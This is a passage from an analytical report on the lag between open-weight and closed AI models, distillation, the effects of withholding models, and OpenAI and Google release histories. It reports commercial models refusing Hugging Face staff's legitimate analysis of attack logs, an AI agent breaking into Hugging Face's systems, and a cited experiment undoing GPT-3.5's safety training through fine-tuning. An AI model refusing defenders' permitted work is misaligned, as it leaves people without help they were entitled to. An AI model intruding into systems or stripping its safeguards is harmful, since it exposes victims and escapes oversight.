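The number of tokens a model may use per task can matter more than the lag itself. In the Lyptus study, GPT-5.3 Codex could handle tasks of 3.1 hours with a limit of two million tokens and 10.5 hours with ten million. At a doubling time of 5.7 months, that difference equals ten months of progress. If one model benefits much more than the other from a larger limit, the estimated lag could change by months. AISI's result for short tasks seems fairly robust to the choice of limit, since each open model still matched the same closed models when AISI raised the limit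 20-fold and used its full set of 96 tasks.

How far open models trail the frontier also depends on the user's hardware. Mozilla's 4.4-month gap applies to open models running on a hosting provider's machines. Tom's Hardware reports that the best open model that fits on one server scores 10 points below the best model on Mozilla's chart, and the best one that fits on a single chip scores 23 points below. Someone who must run a model privately on modest equipment is therefore more than 4.4 months behind. In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched frontier performance within a year or less.

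Measuring from release dates understates the lag, because closed models exist before customers can use them. OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024 and released it on 16 April 2025. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, which scores higher than o3 on Epoch's index, came out in January 2026, nine months after o3's release but 13 months after its announcement. OpenAI must have had a working version of o3 before the announcement. Epoch also warns that its estimate of the lag may be too low because it leaves out closed models that never go on general release.

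RedMonk finds that the wait between a developer's announcement of an open-weight model and the release of its weights has tended to grow, and that the reasons have shifted from safety checks to business. Analysts who date open models by their announcement therefore understate the lag for people who need the weights.

Together, these corrections suggest that the best open-weight models in 2026 were more than four months behind the frontier in general ability. CAISI's estimate of eight months for V4-Pro seems a better guide to unfamiliar tasks, because CAISI used private tests and checked its hosting. Open-weight models are even further behind models that are finished but unreleased, though outsiders cannot measure how much further.

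All of these estimates give the age of the closed models that open ones match today. They don't show how long open developers will need to match today's closed models. AISI warns that its estimate of 4 to 7 months does not predict when open models will repeat the large jumps in hacking ability that two closed models made in April 2026.

### Why followers arrive sooner than falling costs suggest

In the earlier cost example, an actor with $3 million had to wait between 17 months and three years to train an equivalent of a $300 million model. Open-weight developers have matched frontier models in 4 to 8 months. If falling costs were its only advantage, a developer that caught up in four months would need between a third and three-fifths of the leader's budget.

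Epoch AI estimates that training V4-Pro took 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP and training GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10²⁵, although it labels the GPT-5 figure speculative. If each chip performed 400 trillion operations a second and cost $2 an hour, the final training run would have cost about $13 million for V4-Pro and $92 million for GPT-5. If CAISI is right that the models are equally capable, the compute needed to reach that level of capability fell 6.8-fold in eight and a half months, or about 15-fold a year, which is close to the median rate of 16-fold that Scher found.

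V4-Pro's lag therefore fits the faster estimates of falling costs, provided that the follower can spend $13 million on a final run. If experiments and failed attempts raise the total fourfold, as they did for GPT-3, the computing for the whole project costs about $54 million. An actor with $3 million would have to wait another 11 months at the faster rate of falling costs, or 23 months at the slower one. It would then reach GPT-5's level about 19 to 32 months after OpenAI did, even if its engineers were as good as DeepSeek's.

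Besides benefiting from better methods, followers can save money by using distillation and by buying training environments late. These environments are sets of tasks that a model practises on. According to Interconnects, leading American laboratories pay enormous sums for new ones, and fast followers buy the same ones later at a steep discount. Even at that discount, most universities and small companies could not afford them.

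The organisations that close the gap have substantial backing. RedMonk notes that Alibaba supports its models with a cloud business, and that China supports Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai with measures that include a state fund of about $8 billion. High costs have thus kept the number of followers small, but a dozen developers able to spend $50 million are enough to keep the lag short, even if thousands of others cannot afford to train anything comparable.

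The actor with $3 million could still download V4-Pro on the day DeepSeek released it, eight and a half months after GPT-5 came out, without ever paying for a training run. How long a poorly funded actor waits for a capability depends mainly on when a well-funded developer first releases an open model that has it, and falling training costs matter only if no developer does.

The short lag therefore depends on a few companies' business decisions. Meta, once the leading source of large open-weight models, did not release the weights of its 2026 model Muse Spark. RedMonk also notes that Moonshot tightened its licence between Kimi K2 and Kimi K3, and that Alibaba restricts commercial use of its largest Qwen model. If every well-funded developer stopped releasing weights, the small actor in this example would again wait 19 to 32 months for a new capability, or longer if developers also stopped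 publishing their methods.

### What the lag leaves open about caution

The observed lag does not measure how much delay release caution causes. Suppose a laboratory finishes a closed model in January and holds it back for safety tests until April. If an open-weight developer matches it in September, the measured lag is five months, which leaves out the three months of testing.

Suppose a developer finishes a closed model in January but withholds it until April out of caution, and an open model matches it in September. The lag measured from release is five months, but that figure doesn't show whether caution delayed the open model. If the open model's developer was working independently, it would have finished in September anyway, so caution caused no delay and shortened the measured lag from eight months to five by starting the clock later. If it needed the closed model's outputs for training,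 a January release would have let it finish in June. Caution then delayed it by three months, though the measured lag would have been five months either way.

The lag also has causes other than caution. If OpenAI had published GPT-5's weights in August 2025, outsiders would not have had to wait for V4-Pro, but OpenAI had a commercial reason not to publish them. If American restrictions on chip sales to China slow training at DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai, the lag grows even when OpenAI and Google release every model the day they finish it.

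## When withholding a model delays others, and whom it delays

Whether withholding a model delays others depends on what the developer keeps back and whether they can get it, or something as good, from anyone else. OpenAI sold access to GPT-5 from its release, so keeping the weights private did not delay anyone who only wanted to ask it questions. But a hospital that could not send its records to OpenAI had to wait for a comparable open-weight model.

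### What a developer can withhold

| What the developer keeps back | What a follower then lacks |
|---|---|
| The model's existence | Evidence that the approach works, and a reason to try it |
| The method | The design and settings, which it has to find by experiment |
| Training code and data | Working software and prepared text, which it has to make itself |
| The weights | The ability to run the model privately, alter it, or keep it if the service ends |
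| Hosted access | Any use of the model, and any outputs to train on |
| Particular functions | The blocked use, such as writing attacks on software |

Knowing that a model exists can help a rival more than any technical detail. Cottier's best guess is that learning of GPT-3 brought similar work at DeepMind and Google forward by six months (90% interval 1 to 18 months). But large projects are hard to hide. Developers at leading laboratories told Cottier that news sometimes leaks between laboratories, and the journalist Karen Hao appears to have described DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, 11 months before OpenAI announced it.

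Keeping methods, code and data secret mostly means that followers need more time and computing power to catch up. It hinders a small group more than a well-staffed company, which can write its own code.

Keeping weights private also hinders some research, even when anyone can buy hosted access. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* argues that closed models are generally ill-suited to scientific work, because missing information about how developers build and run them makes results harder to interpret. For instance, a developer may change a hosted model between two experiments. Cottier still thought hosted access was enough for a large share of research on how models behave.

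A developer can also sell a model while blocking some of its uses. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) describes Hugging Face's response after an AI agent broke into its systems in July 2026. Staff tried to use commercial models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker, but the models refused because the requests contained real attack commands. This delayed the defenders only until they switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which they ran on their own machines to finish the analysis.

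Keeping the weights private does not always preserve such blocks. Many developers sell fine-tuning, which lets customers train a hosted model further on their own examples. Gomes cites a 2024 experiment by Qi and colleagues, who used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to undo the safety training of GPT-3.5 Turbo with ten examples, for less than $0.20.

### How partial releases fill the gaps

Even when a laboratory guards a model closely, the tools, data and methods that others publish can gradually make it possible to reproduce. Cottier calls this a "diffusion cascade".

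He rated how important each contribution was to the spread of GPT-3-like models, on a scale of one to five. Software for training large models got a five, and method details accumulated across many papers got a four. Smaller open models and public datasets each got a three. The small models scored lower because developers' papers usually described the design of the large ones anyway. The scores are his judgement, and he did not try to predict each contribution's importance in later cascades.

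Meta's OPT-175B, for example, drew on Nvidia's code, EleutherAI's text and the settings in OpenAI's GPT-3 paper. Neither Nvidia nor EleutherAI had a copy of GPT-3 to release, so OpenAI could not have stopped the cascade just by keeping its weights private.

To slow a cascade, a developer would also have to withhold its tools, its data and the details of how it divides work among chips. Even then, it could not control what others publish, and some of them profit from publishing. Nvidia, for example, has published code that helps people train models on its chips. It did not release the weights of its Megatron model. Releasing them would have saved some customers the trouble of training a model.

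Developers who have the published know-how still need chips. The Chinese model PanGu-α had 200 billion weights, more than GPT-3, but its developers apparently trained it on too little text to get the full benefit of that size. Cottier could not tell whether they ran out of money, ran out of time or hit a technical problem they couldn't fix.

### The earliest of several routes

A follower who builds its own model has to wait for the last thing it needs. But a follower with several ways of getting a capability can use whichever comes first. If rival laboratories would release an equivalent model after times *T*₁, *T*₂ and so on, the public's wait is

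*T* = min(*T*₁, *T*₂, …, *T*ₙ)

One laboratory's caution therefore delays the public only until the next source appears.

Suppose a laboratory withholds a finished model while three rivals work on equivalents, each of which would be released after 18 months on average. If the release times are independent and exponential, each rival has about a 1 in 18 chance of releasing in any given month, however long it has already taken. The chance that at least one of the three releases in a given month is about three times as high, so the average wait for the first release is 18 ÷ 3, or 6 months.

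| Rivals willing to release | Average wait | Chance that nobody has released after a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 months | 14% |
| 2 | 9 months | 26% |
| 1 | 18 months | 51% |
| 0 | No release | 100% |

If two of the three rivals also withhold their models, the average wait rises from 6 months to 18, with the first rival adding 3 months and the second adding 9. One laboratory among many therefore causes little delay by withholding its model alone, and most of the delay depends on whether the last few laboratories do the same.

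The exponential assumption exaggerates the benefit of having several rivals. It implies a 15% chance that one of the three will release within the first month, but training and testing a large model takes longer than that unless the rival has nearly finished. If each rival were instead equally likely to release at any time between 12 and 24 months, the average wait would still be 18 months with one rival, but 15 months with three. If two of the three withheld their models, the average wait would then grow by three months instead of twelve.

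Correlated timing has a similar effect. Suppose all three rivals must wait 12 months for the same new chip, and each then needs an independent, exponentially distributed time averaging 6 months. Each still averages 18 months in total, but the first release now comes after an average of 12 + 2 = 14 months. If two of the rivals withhold, the average wait therefore grows by only four months. If all three would release on the same day, two of them could withhold without adding any delay.

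Decisions to withhold can be correlated too. AI21 Labs trained a model similar to GPT-2 and followed OpenAI's release timetable out of respect for colleagues there, even though it did not think the risks justified the delay. A new law or an alarming test result could also lead several laboratories to hold back at once. In the example, few or no rivals would then be willing to release, and the delay would be long.

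The number of rivals matters least when they all lack the same piece of information. If none would start work until the original laboratory announced its result, hiding the model's existence for six months would delay them all by six months, whether there were three or a hundred.

### Distillation

A follower can reproduce a hosted model's capability through distillation, which means training its own model (the student) on the outputs of the hosted one (the teacher), even if the weights never leave the developer's machines. The follower can train on the teacher's answers and also on the probability the teacher assigned to every possible next token. These probabilities convey more than the chosen token alone, but hosted services seldom reveal all of them. The student has different weights from the teacher and approximates its behaviour on the kinds of question the follower asked.

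DeepSeek used distillation openly in January 2025, when it released six smaller models alongside R1. It had made them by training existing open-weight models on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1. That month OpenAI told the *Financial Times* that it had seen some evidence that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models, but it did not publish the evidence.

A year later, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) made a more detailed accusation, claiming that DeepSeek, Moonshot and another Chinese developer, MiniMax, had more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Says DeepSeek, MiniMax Distilled AI Models for Gains* (2026) describes this as a way for Chinese laboratories to improve their models rapidly. Anthropic says distillation is generally legitimate and widely used, since developers routinely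 distil their own models into cheaper versions. It objects that the three companies broke its terms of service and its ban on users in certain regions. Fortune (2026) noted that the line between such extraction and standard industry practice is blurred.

The exchanges seem to have been a cheap addition to training, not a replacement for it. If the answers averaged 1,000 tokens, the three companies together collected 16 billion tokens, about a thousandth of the 15.5 trillion Moonshot used to train Kimi K2. At $15 per million tokens, the answers would have cost $240,000, compared with about $13 million for the final training run of DeepSeek V4-Pro. But 16 million examples is 20 times as many as DeepSeek used for its six small models, so the exchanges could have taught a well-trained model a good deal. Anthropic competes with all three companies, and a count of exchanges doesn't measure how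 much their models improved.

Kimi K3 offers some indirect evidence that withholding capabilities can delay rivals. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, has accused Moonshot of training it on outputs from Anthropic's Fable model. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that this kind of training, called distillation, could explain why K3 does well on general tests and poorly at hacking. Anthropic blocks advanced requests for help with attacks, so a rival can't collect many answers to them. AISI and CAISI tested whether the models could turn 41 known flaws in Google's Chrome browser into working attacks. The leading American models scored 76.2% on average and Kimi K3 scored 32.2%. The American models gained full control of the target in 20 cases and Kimi K3 in none. The institutes had switched off the American models' outer safeguards, so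 the test measured abilities that customers cannot normally reach.

If The Decoder's explanation is right, blocking a function protects against both misuse by customers and copying by rivals. But Moonshot may have spent less effort on hacking, or Kimi K3 may be weaker on any difficult task that developers have not tuned their models for, as other open-weight models have been on private tests. K3 also completed AISI's 32-step simulated attack in one of ten attempts, so it somehow acquired considerable hacking ability.

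A developer that sells access to a model without releasing its weights still gives rivals part of what an open release would, because they can train their own models on its answers, a technique called distillation. If one of those rivals publishes its weights, the benefit reaches people the original developer would never have accepted as customers. The developer can slow this by limiting accounts, watching for suspicious patterns or refusing certain requests, but these measures also inconvenience honest customers.

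### Unequal delays

The people a developer most wants to delay may be the best at finding substitutes for a withheld model. A state agency or organised criminal group may be able to steal weights, distil a hosted model or buy access through an intermediary, while the volunteers who maintain widely used software usually can't. Commey builds a mathematical model around this difference.

In the model, restriction leaves each group to look for a substitute good enough for the task in question. The group finds one at a constant rate of *λ* per year, which is the sum of its rates by theft, distillation, independent development and every other route. The probability that it still has nothing after *t* years is *e*^(−*λt*). An open release would give everyone the model immediately, so what release adds to a group's expected capability by that date is

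gain = *q* × *e*^(−*λt*)

where *q* is how useful the model is to the group. The table sets *q* to 1 for everyone and *t* to one year, and uses Commey's baseline rates of 0.95 for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for defenders.

| Group | Average wait without release | Chance of a substitute within a year | Gain from release after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated adversaries | 12.6 months | 61% | 0.39 |
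| Defenders | 17.1 months | 50% | 0.50 |
| Opportunistic misusers | Very long | Close to 0% | Close to 1 |

On these figures, release helps defenders more than sophisticated adversaries, because more of the adversaries would have found a substitute anyway. It helps opportunistic misusers most. They would misuse a model if it were easy to get but will not steal or build one, so they have few substitutes and withholding delays them most.

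Commey assumed the rates rather than measuring them, and they affect whether defenders or adversaries gain more from release. If adversaries found substitutes at a rate of 0.2 a year and defenders at 1.5, release would add 0.82 to the adversaries and 0.22 to the defenders after a year. The result also depends on how useful the model is to each group. Commey's baseline values make it slightly more useful to adversaries (1.10 against 0.95), which changes the gains after a year to 0.43 for adversaries and 0.47 for defenders. With those values, release adds more to adversaries than to defenders over any period shorter than about seven months.

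The figure for opportunistic misusers looks too high where developers keep publishing open-weight models. Even an opportunist can use such a model, and open-weight developers have recently matched closed ones in four to eight months. If a suitable open-weight model arrived after eight months on average, with exponentially distributed waiting times, the rate for opportunists would be 1.5 a year and the gain from an earlier release would fall from nearly 1 to 0.22. Adversaries and defenders would also get access to the same model on the same day. Commey's model excludes such shared events because it treats each group's search as independent.

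"Sophisticated adversaries" is also a broad category. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, James Zhang (2026) argues that developers often don't make clear which attackers they have in mind when they test a model for danger. He proposes describing attackers by technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organisation, equipment, money and time. A withheld model would help a small group with a chemist and no programmers with different things than it would a state hacking unit, and the two would find substitutes for it at different rates.

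### A head start for defenders

A developer can try to avoid delaying defenders by giving selected ones early access. Commey counts a head start as successful only if the defenders finish deploying their protection before the adversary finds a substitute and before the public release. If defenders finish at a rate of *μ* per year and the private period lasts *τ* years, the chance of success is

*P* = *μ* ÷ (*μ* + *λ*) × (1 − *e*^(−(*μ* + *λ*)*τ*))

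where *λ* is the adversary's rate. The fraction is the chance that the defender wins an unlimited race, and the bracket is the chance that somebody finishes before the public release. With Commey's baseline of *μ* = 2.5, defenders take 4.8 months on average, and a one-year head start works with probability 0.72 × 0.97, or about 70%. The table compares them with slower defenders, who take two years on average (*μ* = 0.5).

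| Length of private access | Defenders who take 4.8 months | Defenders who take two years |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 42% | 10% |
| 6 months | 60% | 18% |
| 12 months | 70% | 26% |
| Unlimited | 72% | 34% |

Faster deployment helps much more than a longer wait. Extending the private period from six months to a year raises the slow defenders' chance by only eight percentage points. Funding them to work at the faster rate would raise that chance from 18% to 60% without delaying the public further.

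These deployment rates are assumptions too. After a flaw is found, somebody still has to write a fix, test it and persuade thousands of users to install it. The formula covers one representative deployment and leaves out faulty fixes, defenders who were not invited, and leaks from those who were.

Commey weighs the harms and benefits of four policies: controlled access, private access followed by release, open weights with removable safeguards, and open weights with minimal restrictions. At his baseline values, the best policy is 1.72 years of private access before release. That is close to the two-year maximum he allowed, and he warns against reading it as a recommendation. Across 2,048 combinations of assumptions, open weights with safeguards was best in 44% and controlled access in 18%. Controlled access was best in 8% of combinations when he narrowed the range of assumptions and in 32%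 when he widened it. These percentages depend on the inputs he chose and are not probabilities that a policy is right.

### Arguments for and against withholding

A developer can publish a withheld model later if it proves harmless, but cannot recall the copies of a published one if it proves dangerous. This matters because existing tests can reveal danger but cannot establish safety, as the machine-learning professor David Krueger, quoted by Zhang, told Canadian legislators in 2026. Zhang adds that in cybersecurity an attacker needs to succeed only once while a defender has to guard against every attack, so giving both sides the same tool may favour the attacker, at least for a while.

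Withholding a model achieves less when similar models are already available. Researchers use the term "marginal risk" for the danger a model adds to what is already available. In OpenAI's 2025 tests, its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model on practical biology knowledge. Open-weight models from DeepSeek and Moonshot scored about the same, so withholding gpt-oss-120b would have denied misusers little of the knowledge that test measures. OpenAI's researchers still concluded that releasing it could add some new capability in biology.

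A common objection to secrecy is that it provokes others into building open alternatives. EleutherAI, Meta and the makers of BLOOM all presented their models partly as a response to restricted access. In 2022, Cottier gave a 70% chance that for the next five years some developer would stay within a year of the frontier and want to share what it had. Open-weight models have so far stayed about that close. But a provoked alternative usually arrives later than the withheld model would have, as OPT-175B did, so provocation can shorten the delay without eliminating it. The larger drawback for a cautious developer comes afterwards, if the provoked group stays active and releases later models too.

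That reaction also explains less of the recent competition. China's government promotes open-source AI at home and abroad, and Chinese developers have their own commercial reasons to publish, so they might well have released their models even if OpenAI had published everything.

Gomes argues that restriction pushes people towards less visible suppliers. He cites a smuggling network that moved at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025, and a survey in which 69% of organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited AI tools. Neither example measures what happens when a developer withholds a model, since one concerns controls on chips and the other concerns employers' rules, but both make it plausible that some users would turn to a supplier with weaker monitoring.

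Another objection is that withholding concentrates power. The owner of a closed model decides who may use it, for what and at what price, and can see what customers ask. Gomes notes that the United States has about three-quarters of the computing power in the world's AI clusters and China about 15%, so most countries cannot train a replacement. In 2019 the digital-rights group EFF warned that OpenAI's refusal to publish all of GPT-2 threatened the custom of open publication, on which much academic research depended.

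Publishing a model's weights spreads power only to people who can afford to run it, and may increase total harm even as it makes access more equal. A developer can make power less concentrated without a general release by letting outside researchers examine the model or by giving a vetted copy to hospitals and emergency responders. Commey suggests providing vetted copies to organisations that might find a hosted model refusing their requests during an attack. Someone still has to choose the recipients, though, and a company may favour its best customers.

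### Caution and commercial secrecy

Hosted access brings in subscriptions, makes customers dependent and supplies data on how people use the model. Commey points out that a laboratory gets these benefits whether or not restricting the model makes anyone safer. The laboratory may therefore restrict a model more than the public interest requires. Preventing distillation likewise protects a company's safeguards and its product. When OpenAI hid the full reasoning of its o1 model from users in 2024, it listed competitive advantage among its reasons.

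A company's stated motives are weak evidence, because caution is a more flattering explanation than commercial interest. Its conduct is better evidence when the two motives would lead it to act differently. Keeping the weights while selling access fits either motive. Turning away paying customers means giving up revenue, so it is better evidence of caution, although a laboratory short of chips might do the same. A company that sells a model but blocks help with hacking also gives up some revenue, but it may do so out of concern for victims or to avoid lawsuits and bad publicity.

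The timing of a release can also mislead people about why a company withheld the model. When a rival launches a model, a company that withheld its own for profit may release it to protect sales, and a cautious company may do the same because withholding no longer protects anyone.

A company may also publish a model out of self-interest, to undercut a competitor that charges for a similar one or to make its own technology the standard, while any misuse harms other people.

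Even sincere caution may cause no delay if commercial reasons would have kept the model private anyway. A laboratory that would keep its weights private for two years to protect its sales, and for one year out of caution, releases them after two years with or without the caution. If it would instead wait 30 months out of caution, the caution adds six months. Commercial secrecy accounts for the other 24 months only if the laboratory would have released the weights immediately without either motive.

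## Release decisions at OpenAI and Google, 2019 to 2025

Between 2019 and 2022, OpenAI and Google withheld all or part of most of their strongest generative models, usually citing the risk of harm as at least one reason. In most of these cases, both the decision and the first substitute can be dated, and the time between them is a rough upper limit on how long the decision delayed access.

### GPT-2

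On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model in four sizes, the largest with 1.5 billion weights. It published a paper, some code and the smallest model, which has 124 million weights, but withheld the larger models, the training text and the training code. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) attributed the decision to "concerns about malicious applications of the technology". *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) listed fake news, impersonation in emails and automated abuse on social media among these applications.

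OpenAI then released the larger models in stages: 355 million weights in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) describes the plan as an attempt to gain time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt.

OpenAI also had reasons for its decision that did not depend on GPT-2 being dangerous. *Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's thesis based largely on interviews with AI researchers, quotes a senior member of OpenAI who called the decision partly symbolic. He expected rapid progress and wanted researchers to change their publishing habits before the models became more dangerous. OpenAI's staff also wanted to frame the discussion before Google did, having noticed that Google researchers were describing the generation of long, realistic articles as an exciting use of a similar method. MIT Technology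 Review (2019) reported that some outsiders dismissed the decision as a publicity stunt.

Other groups soon trained similar models.

| Developer and model | Announced in 2019 | What outsiders could get |
|---|---|---|
| University of Washington and Allen Institute for AI, Grover | May | Code and smaller models; the largest on request, then publicly in September |
| Connor Leahy, a student in Munich | June | Code and smaller models |
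| Nvidia, Megatron | August | Code, but not the weights |
| Two Brown University students, OpenGPT-2 | August | Full weights |
| Salesforce, CTRL | September | Full weights |

Copying GPT-2 took little money or experience. Leahy, an undergraduate who had never used this type of model, estimated in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* that he spent 200 hours and €600 to €800, though Google lent him the training chips for free. He told Shevlane that the code OpenAI had released was about 80% of what he needed. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues valued the cloud computing for the Brown copy at about $50,000, and Google donated this computing as well. The two master's students who made the copy had no experience with language models.

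The copies varied in quality. Gokaslan and colleagues reported prediction errors similar to GPT-2's on most of their test sets, even though they had to guess how OpenAI had cleaned its text. Leahy later wrote in the notes to his code that he had not matched the original's performance and could not find out why.

OpenGPT-2, a copy of GPT-2, appeared in late August, about six months after OpenAI announced GPT-2 and ten weeks before it released the full model. The staged release therefore delayed anyone willing to use the copy by about six months rather than nine. Shevlane estimates that 4 to 7 months passed before a malicious actor could have downloaded a similar model. Someone who posed convincingly as a researcher might have obtained one slightly sooner, because Grover's lead author searched Google for the names of researchers who emailed him and then sent them the largest version.

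By August, releasing the full model would also have made little difference. In a survey that OpenAI reported, people rated the credibility of the full model's text at 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the version with 774 million weights.

The delay lasted six months only because most people who could have ended it chose not to. OpenAI said in August that it had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, none of which had released a full-size model. Leahy had planned to publish his replication on 1 July, but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. Most companies and universities could afford the $50,000 price, so the delay ended as soon as one group willing to release its model finished training it. The Grover team helped end the delay by publishing its training code, on which the Brown students based theirs.

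OpenAI's secrecy also attracted imitators. Leahy told Shevlane that the mystique around GPT-2 made copying it more appealing. The Brown students rebuilt the unreleased training text as a public dataset, OpenWebText. Four years later, it still had close to 500,000 downloads a month, according to Brown University's *AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students goes viral* (2023).

Rowan Zellers, who led the Grover project, thought withholding the large models was itself dangerous because it kept researchers from developing defences. His team had found that a model trained to write fake news could be adapted to detect it. OpenAI shared GPT-2 with four research partners, but most researchers had to wait for the public release.

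By November OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Delaying the full model probably doesn't alone explain this, since the version with 774 million weights had been public since August and wrote almost as convincingly. But Solaiman and colleagues looked for misuse mainly on public forums, and warned that they could not see what governments or sophisticated criminals were doing.

Copying GPT-2 has since become very cheap. Willison (2024) describes a recipe by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that trains the smallest version in 90 minutes for $20. Within two months, Karpathy had trained the largest version for $672, about 1.3% of the Brown estimate.

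### GPT-3

OpenAI delayed the GPT-3 paper, never released the weights, and offered the model only through its own servers. Cottier estimates that GPT-3's final training run cost $12 million, 240 times the Brown estimate for GPT-2. Far fewer people could therefore afford to undo OpenAI's decision by training a similar model.

Cottier guesses, with low confidence, that training ended in October 2019, seven months before the paper came out. He allows three months for testing and writing, which leaves a deliberate delay of about four months. Shevlane found that people at OpenAI discussed whether the paper would speed up the field and held it back for some months. They also kept the paper dull and did not publish the blog post that normally accompanied an important result.

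The delay probably slowed rivals by less than four months. In January 2020 OpenAI had already published a paper on scaling laws, which let developers predict how a model will improve with more weights, text and computing. A rival could have concluded from it that a much larger model was worth building, although GPT-3 was far more persuasive evidence.

Most of GPT-3's publicity came from the hosted service. Google searches for the model stayed at 1% to 2% of their peak for six weeks after the paper came out, then reached the peak in late July, when early users were showing off programs the model had written. Hosting let OpenAI watch for abuse and forbid uses such as targeted political messaging. It also gave thousands of people a reason to want a model like GPT-3.

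By then, OpenAI had become a for-profit company, and GPT-3 was its first product. Shevlane describes the service as both an attempt to make money and an experiment in controlling how people use a model. Selling access was reason enough to keep the weights private, so researchers might have waited the same 23 months for OPT-175B even if OpenAI had not been cautious.

The waiting list for the service is better evidence of caution, because OpenAI was turning away potential customers. It opened the list in June 2020 and dropped it in November 2021. In August 2021, AI21 Labs opened a service with a similar model, Jurassic-1, to anyone who signed up. A developer who joined OpenAI's list when it opened and never got access therefore waited about 14 months for a substitute. However, OpenAI may have restricted access partly because it was short of chips.

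### How much GPT-3 sped up its rivals

Cottier estimates that GPT-3 appeared 11 months earlier than experts would have expected just before its release, with a 90% interval of 5 to 17 months. This figure is a weighted average of three estimates.

| Basis of the estimate | Expected date | Months after GPT-3 | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trend in the training compute of notable models | June 2022 | 25 | 30% |
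| The same trend, allowing for a model that uses ten times as much | July 2020 | 2 | 50% |
| A researcher's remark that GPT-3 sped up others by about a year | May 2021 | 12 | 20% |

The weighted average is 0.3 × 25 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.2 × 12 = 10.9 months. Half of the weight is on the estimate that GPT-3 came only two months early. Cottier preferred this estimate because the largest models had often used about ten times as much compute as the trend, so an expert would have allowed for such an outlier. Of the other two estimates, one is based on a trend for average models, which is likely to give too late a date, and the other on a single offhand comment. With equal weights, the average would be 13 months.

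He estimates a smaller effect on Google and DeepMind, of six months. He reduced the estimate partly because Iulia Turc, a former Google engineer who had worked on language models, told him that GPT-3 was impressive engineering but not surprising. Interest in such models had also been growing since 2018. Geoffrey Irving told him that DeepMind had started scaling up its models before GPT-3 came out, but that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push". No other developer announced a comparable model until May 2021, when the Korean company Naver did, which suggests that most of these projects began after GPT-3.

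If Cottier's central estimates are right, publishing the paper four months earlier would have sped up rivals by as much as ten months instead of six. OpenAI's caution could therefore have delayed rivals by up to four months, but only keeping GPT-3 secret would have prevented the remaining six-month speedup. A laboratory that keeps its weights private can still speed up diffusion by showing others what works. But OpenAI could not have sold GPT-3 or used it to attract researchers without revealing that it existed.

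### Gopher, LaMDA and PaLM

DeepMind published its Gopher paper in December 2021, nine months later than Cottier estimates it could have. It never released the weights, training text or code. Irving told Cottier that DeepMind withheld them to reduce the "diffusion of objects that can cause harm if not aligned further". Cottier suspects that DeepMind delayed the paper for the same reason, but nobody there told him so.

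Cottier thinks DeepMind's delay in publishing Gopher significantly slowed the spread of models like GPT-3, but there is reason to doubt the effect was large. By March 2021, when DeepMind could have published, its rivals already knew from GPT-3 that very large models were useful. Naver, AI21 Labs, and Nvidia with Microsoft all announced models at least as large as GPT-3 before Gopher's paper appeared. An earlier paper would have given them useful training details and perhaps saved some experiments, but they did not need it to start. Outsiders who wanted a downloadable model as good as Gopher probably had to wait for Meta's LLaMA in February 2023, 26 months after DeepMind finished training Gopher.

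Google had meanwhile built LaMDA, a model for conversation that it demonstrated in May 2021, and PaLM, a model with 540 billion weights that it announced in April 2022. It released neither. Turc told Cottier that ethical concerns were "the single most important reason" Google did not release the models Turc knew about. According to Turc, managers worried about generative models falling into the wrong hands, and Google hesitated to use them even in internal products.

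That last detail supports Turc's account, because avoiding a useful tool internally does not keep it from competitors. But Turc is only one witness, and Google may also have been cautious because a chatbot that made things up could damage the reputation of its profitable search engine. Google also did not withhold every large model. In October 2019, while OpenAI was still holding back the largest GPT-2, Google published the weights of T5, which was seven times the size. Google had built T5 mainly for tasks such as translation and summarising, so it could still have been worried specifically about models that write freely.

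Google's decision to withhold LaMDA may also have driven away two leading developers who had worked on it, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas. They left in 2021 and founded Character.AI, which opened its chatbots to the public in September 2022. *The Wall Street Journal* later reported that they had pressed Google to release its chatbot and grown frustrated.

The first downloadable substitute for PaLM was again LLaMA, which came out nearly 11 months after Google announced PaLM. Meta reported that LLaMA's largest version performed about as well as PaLM. Google opened PaLM to selected outside developers a few weeks after LLaMA came out. OpenAI offered somewhat weaker hosted models throughout this period.

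### The open response

Leahy, who had decided against publishing his copy of GPT-2, co-founded EleutherAI in 2020 to build open models. The group released GPT-NeoX-20B in February 2022. Meta followed with OPT-175B in May, and in July a collaboration called BigScience released BLOOM, with 176 billion weights. BigScience said that only a few industrial laboratories could fully use large models, and that it wanted to change this.

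These projects differed in how much they released. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) ranks releases in six levels from fully closed to fully open. EleutherAI's earlier models, GPT-Neo and GPT-J, are at the open end because EleutherAI published the training text and code as well as the weights. Solaiman puts BLOOM there too because BigScience developed it in the open, although Cottier found that its complete training text was not available. OPT-175B is one level less open, and Meta did not publish its complete training text either. More than 1,000 researchers took part in BigScience, so the project also taught many people outside large companies how to build such a model.

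Cottier estimated that access to OPT-175B and BLOOM would bring forward progress on practical language tasks by only half a month, with a 90% interval of zero to two months. Researchers could already study GPT-3 through OpenAI's service, and Google and DeepMind had better models of their own. The open releases mattered most to people who wanted to alter a model or study its internal workings.

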